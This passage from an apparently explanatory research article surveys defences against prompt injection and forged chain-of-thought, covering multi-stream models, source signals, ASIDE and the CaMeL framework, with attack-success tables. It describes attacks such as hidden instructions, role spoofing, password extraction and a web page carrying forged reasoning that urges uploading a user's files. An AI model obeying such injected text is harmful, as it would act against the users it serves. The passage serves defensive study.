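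A gap is a less specific signal than a source vector. It separates two messages but doesn't identify who wrote either, and ordinary text can also be 512 tokens away from the system message. Wang and colleagues tested only the boundary between system and user, but a reasoning agent's input has many boundaries, and the model would have to infer what each one meant.

### A separate stream for each role

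*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most radical proposal, replaces the single sequence of messages with a format resembling a table, with a column for each role and a row for each moment. At every step, the model reads the new tokens in the input columns and writes one token in each output column, or leaves that cell empty. It can therefore reason in one column while the user is still typing in another.

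Each stream has its own position count, starting from zero, and its own learned vector, which the model adds to all of that stream's tokens. A token can draw on earlier rows in every column but not on later ones. The user's text can therefore still influence the model's reasoning, which is necessary for answering the question, but the user can't write in the reasoning column.

Su and colleagues trained two base models on ordinary instructions, once with separate streams and once with everything in a single stream. They used no attack examples.

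| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, single stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, single stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, hidden instructions | 76% | 42% | 81% | 42% |
| TensorTrust, direct attacks | 76% | 55% | 75% | 47% |
| Gandalf, password extraction | 98% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

The improvement is substantial for a method with no security training, but two of the three attacks still succeeded about half the time and the third nearly always did.

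These tests used streams for the system, the user and the assistant, but none for reasoning. In a different experiment, Su and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with eight internal thinking streams, but they used it to study whether observers could follow its thoughts. Running CoT Forgery on that model would be an obvious next step.

### Why a model might ignore a reliable signal

An outsider can't forge any of these signals, but that was already true of special tokens. A model can neglect both because the style of the text predicts its role just as well in training.

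A stronger signal helps, though perhaps not enough. In the two-cue calculation, suppose the new signal is three times as large as the style cue. Gradient descent changes its weight three times as fast, and that weight multiplies a number three times as large, so the signal's contribution grows nine times as fast as the style cue's. A model that starts with a contribution of 2 from style and none from the signal will have 2.2 from style and 1.8 from the signal by the time real reasoning scores 4. Forged reasoning in a user message then scores 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, so the model still gives it a 60% probability of being its own, compared with 88% when the signal is no larger than the style cue. More training would eventually push this below 50%, but by then the model makes such small errors on ordinary text that its weights hardly change.

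Llama 3.1 8B may show something similar. With ASIDE, its activations perfectly separated instructions from data, starting at the first layer. The model made little use of that separation against attacks placed at the end of the data, which still succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 43% without ASIDE.

Training on examples in which style and source conflict would encourage a model to rely on the new signal, as it would with the tag. Wu and colleagues found that source vectors worked far better after training on attacks, which supports combining such training with a source signal. But Edelman and colleagues note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the studies of source vectors, position gaps and separate streams did not test imitations of special tokens.

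Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more attack patterns. Researchers could also use the intervention from the ASIDE study, sending the same forgery once with the user's signal and once with the reasoning signal. If the model relied on the signal, it should follow the forgery much more often in the second case. If it followed both equally, it would still be identifying reasoning by its style. Even a model that passed this test could be misled by prefilled reasoning, or by a forged rule that it had restated in its own reasoning, because both would carry the reasoning signal.

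### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and controls what outside text can do. The framework divides the work between two models, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out. A quarantined model reads web pages and other untrusted text, and can only return values for the program to use. The software labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call.

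Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a soup recipe to the address at the bottom of a web page. The planning model writes a program that fetches the page, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the recipe. If the page also contains forged reasoning in favour of uploading the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may be completely fooled, but it can't add an upload to the program.

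*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a case in which an injection can't change an email's subject or body but can affect the recipient. The recipient keeps its "untrusted" label, so a rule can block the email or ask the user to confirm it. The paper also proves, for a formal version of systems that label data this way, that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value labelled as trusted.

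This protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises its own reasoning, and it needs no retraining. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the approach for companies that can't retrain their models, but notes that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. Dividing the work also makes the system less flexible. For example, a planning model that never sees a project's README file can't follow the instructions in it, even when the user wants it to.

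CaMeL offers much less protection against forged reasoning in a chat message, because it treats the user's request as trusted. The umbrella notes would go straight to the planning model, which could treat them as its own conclusion and plan to fetch a forecast. The company could block that step with a rule against calling a weather service. But many of the harmful requests in the CoT Forgery experiments needed only a written answer, which a check on tool calls would not block.
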